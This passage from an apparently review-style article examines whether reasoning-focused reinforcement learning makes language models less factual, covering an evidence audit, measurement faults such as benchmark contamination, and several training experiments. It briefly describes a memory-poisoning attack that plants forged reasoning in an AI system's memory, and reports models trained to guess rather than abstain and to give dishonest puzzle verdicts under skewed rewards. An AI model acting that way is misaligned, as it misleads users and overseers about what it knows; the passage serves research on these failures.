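FSPO and the all-or-nothing reward greatly reduced errors without reducing mathematical skill, so reasoning training doesn't have to produce high error rates. These results don't show that the usual reward caused the errors, because a new reward can also reduce errors that reasoning training didn't cause. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not a reasoning model. Nearly half of the claims in its long answers were unsupported before this training, and their reward halved that figure.

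*TruthRL* provides better evidence about the cause because it compares the ordinary kind of reward with the remedy, using the same starting models and training questions. Errors rose when abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer and fell when it earned more. This supports guessing as an explanation for the errors when models are trained on factual questions. Shi and colleagues' results with unanswerable mathematics problems also support this explanation.

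None of these experiments showed both that training a model on mathematics made it less factual and that changing only the reward prevented this. The matched comparison that Yu and colleagues propose could test whether the reward is the cause. If errors rose only in runs without a penalty for wrong answers, the reward would be responsible. If they rose equally with and without the penalty, the cause would more likely be something the runs share, such as the narrow range of training questions.

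## Reviews that audit the evidence

Yu and colleagues looked for a study in which one specified change improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable about facts, with everything else held constant. They assessed 58 sources and found none that showed this.

### The criterion

For each comparison, Yu and colleagues take two differences between the changed model and its control. Δ*R* is the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* is the change in factual reliability, and higher is better on both scales. The comparison shows a trade-off if

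Δ*R* > δ₁ and Δ*F* < −δ₂

Researchers have to choose the margins δ₁ and δ₂, the smallest gain and the smallest loss that would matter, before the evaluation. The data support both results only if the joint confidence region, the set of Δ*R* and Δ*F* values compatible with the data, lies entirely beyond both margins.

Suppose both margins are 2 points. One training run raises mathematics scores by 10 points, with a plausible range of 7 to 13, and lowers factual accuracy by 4 points, with a range of 1 to 7. This run fails the test because the true loss in accuracy could be as small as 1 point.

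The comparison must also be matched in the sense described earlier, and researchers must measure reasoning ability directly, because a longer trace or the label "reasoning model" doesn't count as a gain in reasoning ability.

Of the 58 sources, 34 came from the survey's collection of 312 and 24 from further searches. Yu and colleagues describe the collection as curated, not exhaustive, and they used titles to decide which of the extra sources to read first. They could therefore have missed a relevant experiment in a paper about another topic.

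The table shows why four of the sources failed.

| Source | What it compared | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 12 pairs of released models | Data, rewards and training algorithms varied together, with no separate threshold for reasoning |
| *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* | Qwen3 with reasoning off and on | Prompts and sampling settings differed, and reasoning ability had no separate measure |
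| Zhao and colleagues | The same models with more and less reasoning | The study counted reasoning tokens, not reasoning ability |
| Li and Ng | Models before and after training that included FSPO | Training for reasoning and training for factuality changed together |

The second source would have failed the criterion even with identical settings, because reasoning raised Qwen3's average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found clear increases in errors, but to meet the criterion they would also have needed to test mathematics at each reasoning length. Li and Ng also came close. They trained one model with only the answer reward, and could have measured most of what the criterion requires by comparing that model's factual scores before and after training.

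Yu and colleagues stress that a source that fails the test leaves the trade-off unresolved rather than showing there is no harm. They describe their result as a finding about how researchers design and report studies. Most of these sources never set out to run the test, so the 58 failures don't count as 58 searches that found no harm.

### Whether the test is too strict

The audit's statistical requirements are hard to meet. If two checkpoints each answer about half of 1,000 questions correctly, chance can easily shift the difference between them by 4 points. With SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the shift is about 2 points, and a second training run could add further variation. But when Yu and colleagues repeated the audit without requiring margins or reports of uncertainty, still no source passed, so the main obstacles were what the studies varied and what they measured.

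The test is stricter than some practical decisions require. A company choosing between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 needs to know which makes fewer errors on its questions, regardless of which training stage is responsible. A developer deciding whether to change the reward does need to know the cause. The test also doesn't count cases where a model loses facts without reasoning any better, which would be worse for users than a trade-off.

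Yu and colleagues propose a different rule for deciding whether to release a system's answers, based on coverage (the share of requests the system answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). In their example, a system answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 wrong, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.5%. Those rates are acceptable to someone who requires at least 55% coverage and at most 0.6% risk, but not to someone who tolerates at most 0.2% risk.

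A more serious difficulty is deciding what *F* should be. From o1 to o3, accuracy on PersonQA rose by 12 points and the error rate rose by 17, so Δ*F* is positive if judged by accuracy and negative if judged by errors. In Damani and colleagues' run on mathematics, accuracy on other subjects rose while the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. Yu and colleagues treat calibration as separate from factuality, so that run shows no factual loss under their definitions. For future experiments on rewards, they recommend measuring false answers, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions, which would avoid having to choose a single measure.

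The choice of *F* also affects the experiments on refusals and missing tools. Yu and colleagues cite both sets of experiments to support the hypothesis that rewards favour answering, but leave them out of their table of representative candidates. Yin and colleagues' run on grade-school word problems has nearly the right structure, because it followed one model from a common starting point, and the model's mathematics score and rate of tool hallucinations both rose.

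Yu and colleagues say that tool experiments identify failures of action. But the rate Yin and colleagues report combines such failures with false statements about the world, so it can't provide a value for Δ*F*. The refusal test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* can't either, because it includes only unanswerable questions. Neither experiment passes the audit, but both are controlled evidence that mathematics training makes models answer when they shouldn't, so they deserve more prominence than the audit gives them.

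### Experiments that Yu and colleagues propose

Besides the experiment with randomly assigned rewards, Yu and colleagues propose tests of whether errors build up within a reasoning trace. One would start a model from the same partial trace each time, then vary how many unchecked claims it makes, whether it verifies them and when it stops. Researchers would count corrections as well as new errors, because a longer trace creates opportunities for both. In their survey, Yu and colleagues rate the existing evidence on this question as limited or mixed.

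Another test would insert a supported, unsupported or refuted statement into a model's reasoning trace and check whether the model reuses it. This would improve on the comparison by Gekhman and colleagues, who observed false facts in traces but didn't insert them. The only direct evidence of reuse that Yu and colleagues found comes from an attack in which someone stores forged reasoning in an AI system's memory and the system later relies on it. This shows that reuse is possible, but not how often it happens without an attacker.

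### Applying the criterion to two later papers

The survey covers work available by 30 August 2026, so it includes neither Atmakuru and Goyal nor Bottman and Oblomkov. The following judgements are our own.

Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment doesn't meet the criterion. They trained models on factual questions and reported no separate measure of reasoning, so Δ*R* can't be calculated. The sign of Δ*F* is also unclear, because the models answered more new questions correctly while learning falsehoods from their own traces. They compared against false statements from questions outside the training set rather than a second model trained with a different reward.

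A second run could start from the same checkpoint and penalise false statements in the traces. Both models would then be tested on mathematics. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement might suppress the habit of trying an idea and abandoning it, which helps with reasoning. If they are right, the second model would be more factual but worse at mathematics than the model trained with the ordinary reward, which is the trade-off Yu and colleagues were looking for.

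Bottman and Oblomkov's design comes much closer to meeting the criterion, since they gave copies of the same model different rewards and often repeated the runs. In three runs on logic puzzles with three-step proofs, the reward for an honest verdict was slightly too low. The model gave the honest verdict on 94% of the relevant puzzles before training, on 4–15% after 40 training steps and on 20–47% after 160. When it attempted supporting work, the share that was valid rose from 66% to above 72%.

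The gain in reasoning appears only if we exclude the puzzles the model stopped attempting. Across all the puzzles, it produced far fewer valid proofs than before, so the result is not the trade-off it appears to be. The false verdicts were also about puzzles rather than facts about the world.

Their comparison of a checker with a lottery is better controlled, and its result suggests the opposite. In the nine pairs that started below the threshold, five checked runs ended honest and no lottery run did, a difference that chance would produce about 1.5% of the time. The checked models also got better at the task, so rewarding verified work can improve both skill and honesty.

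### Faults in measuring reasoning gains

The criterion depends on an accurate value for Δ*R*. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that many reported gains from RLVR are unreliable. They accept that the method works on mathematics and code, but identify three common faults in how researchers measure its effects.

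A trained model may get more attempts at each problem than the model it is compared with. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Comparing five attempts after training with one attempt before would show a gain of 53 percentage points even if training had changed nothing.

Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same prompts and checking program, averaging the scores from 32 attempts at each problem. Open-RS3, a model with 1.5 billion weights, had a reported score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition but scored 30.9% in the retest. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model Open-RS3 was trained from, scored 31.2%, so the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning disappeared.

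Extra attempts may not be the reason in this case. The original developers reported a single-attempt score of 46.7%, or 14 of the competition's 30 problems, so luck could have played a large part. Tu and colleagues say that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points. One Nemotron model's score instead rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on another competition set.

An inflated reasoning score can make a model appear to have traded factual accuracy for better reasoning. If Open-RS3 had also made more factual errors than its parent, the published figures would have suggested such a trade-off, even though the new figures show no improvement in reasoning.

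### Abstentions that become answers

The second fault affects Δ*F*. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions and counted the replies with no answer. They also measured accuracy on shared questions (those every compared model attempted), which removes the direct effect of answering more often. The last column shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on those questions.

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration gap |
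|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.69 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

All the reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered. Tu and colleagues present this as a downside of RLVR, but among the Qwen models, the distilled ones, which learned by imitation, show nearly the same drop as those trained with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on reasoning can have the same side effects.

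DeepSeek-R1 also answered more of the questions than V3, but it was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both models answered. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that R1 is better than V3 at short factual questions. Some of the questions counted as unanswered may reflect formatting failures, because the count includes any reply from which the researchers couldn't extract an answer.

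A change in how willing a model is to answer can therefore hide a factual loss or be mistaken for one. To prevent this, Tu and colleagues want every accuracy figure to be reported with a measure of calibration, the abstention rate, and accuracy on shared questions.

### Test problems the model has seen before

The third fault is contamination, which occurs when test problems or their answers appear in a model's training text. To detect it, Tu and colleagues showed models only the beginning of a problem and had them complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older set, when given the first 80% of each problem, while a Llama model correctly answered 2.8%.

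Qwen's result on AIME is harder to explain without memorisation. Given only the first 40% of each 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 5 of 30 right (16.7%), about the same as its average of 15.6% with the whole problem. It got none right when given only part of each 2025 problem, and those problems didn't exist when the model came out.

Contamination can exaggerate the reasoning gain, because training may make a model better at retrieving answers it has memorised. Many of the training experiments on factual errors started from Qwen2.5 models, so their gains on older mathematics sets may overstate how much reasoning improved. Contamination wouldn't account for an increase in factual errors, but it would make the increase look more like a trade-off for a new skill.

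### A released model that comes close

DAPO-Qwen-32B's reasoning gain remains after these checks. Its developers trained it from Qwen2.5-32B using reinforcement learning on mathematics, without supervised fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues measured a score of 51.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, slightly above the published 50%. On the 2025 problems, it scored 37.0%, compared with 9.2% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Yao and colleagues tested the same pair on factual questions and found a loss of 3.8 points on SimpleQA and 5.6 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA drop is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, because the test used nearly 18,000 of them. Together, the two studies show a large gain in reasoning and a smaller loss of factual accuracy after reinforcement learning alone. A reviewer who judges each source separately would miss this combination.

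The pair still doesn't meet the criterion. Nobody set the margins in advance, and the factual prompts may have suited the pretrained model better than the trained one. Yao and colleagues also counted only right answers, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from abstentions or unfinished replies. The weights of both models are public, so researchers could check both possibilities without new training. They could try several prompt formats, sample many answers to each question, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.
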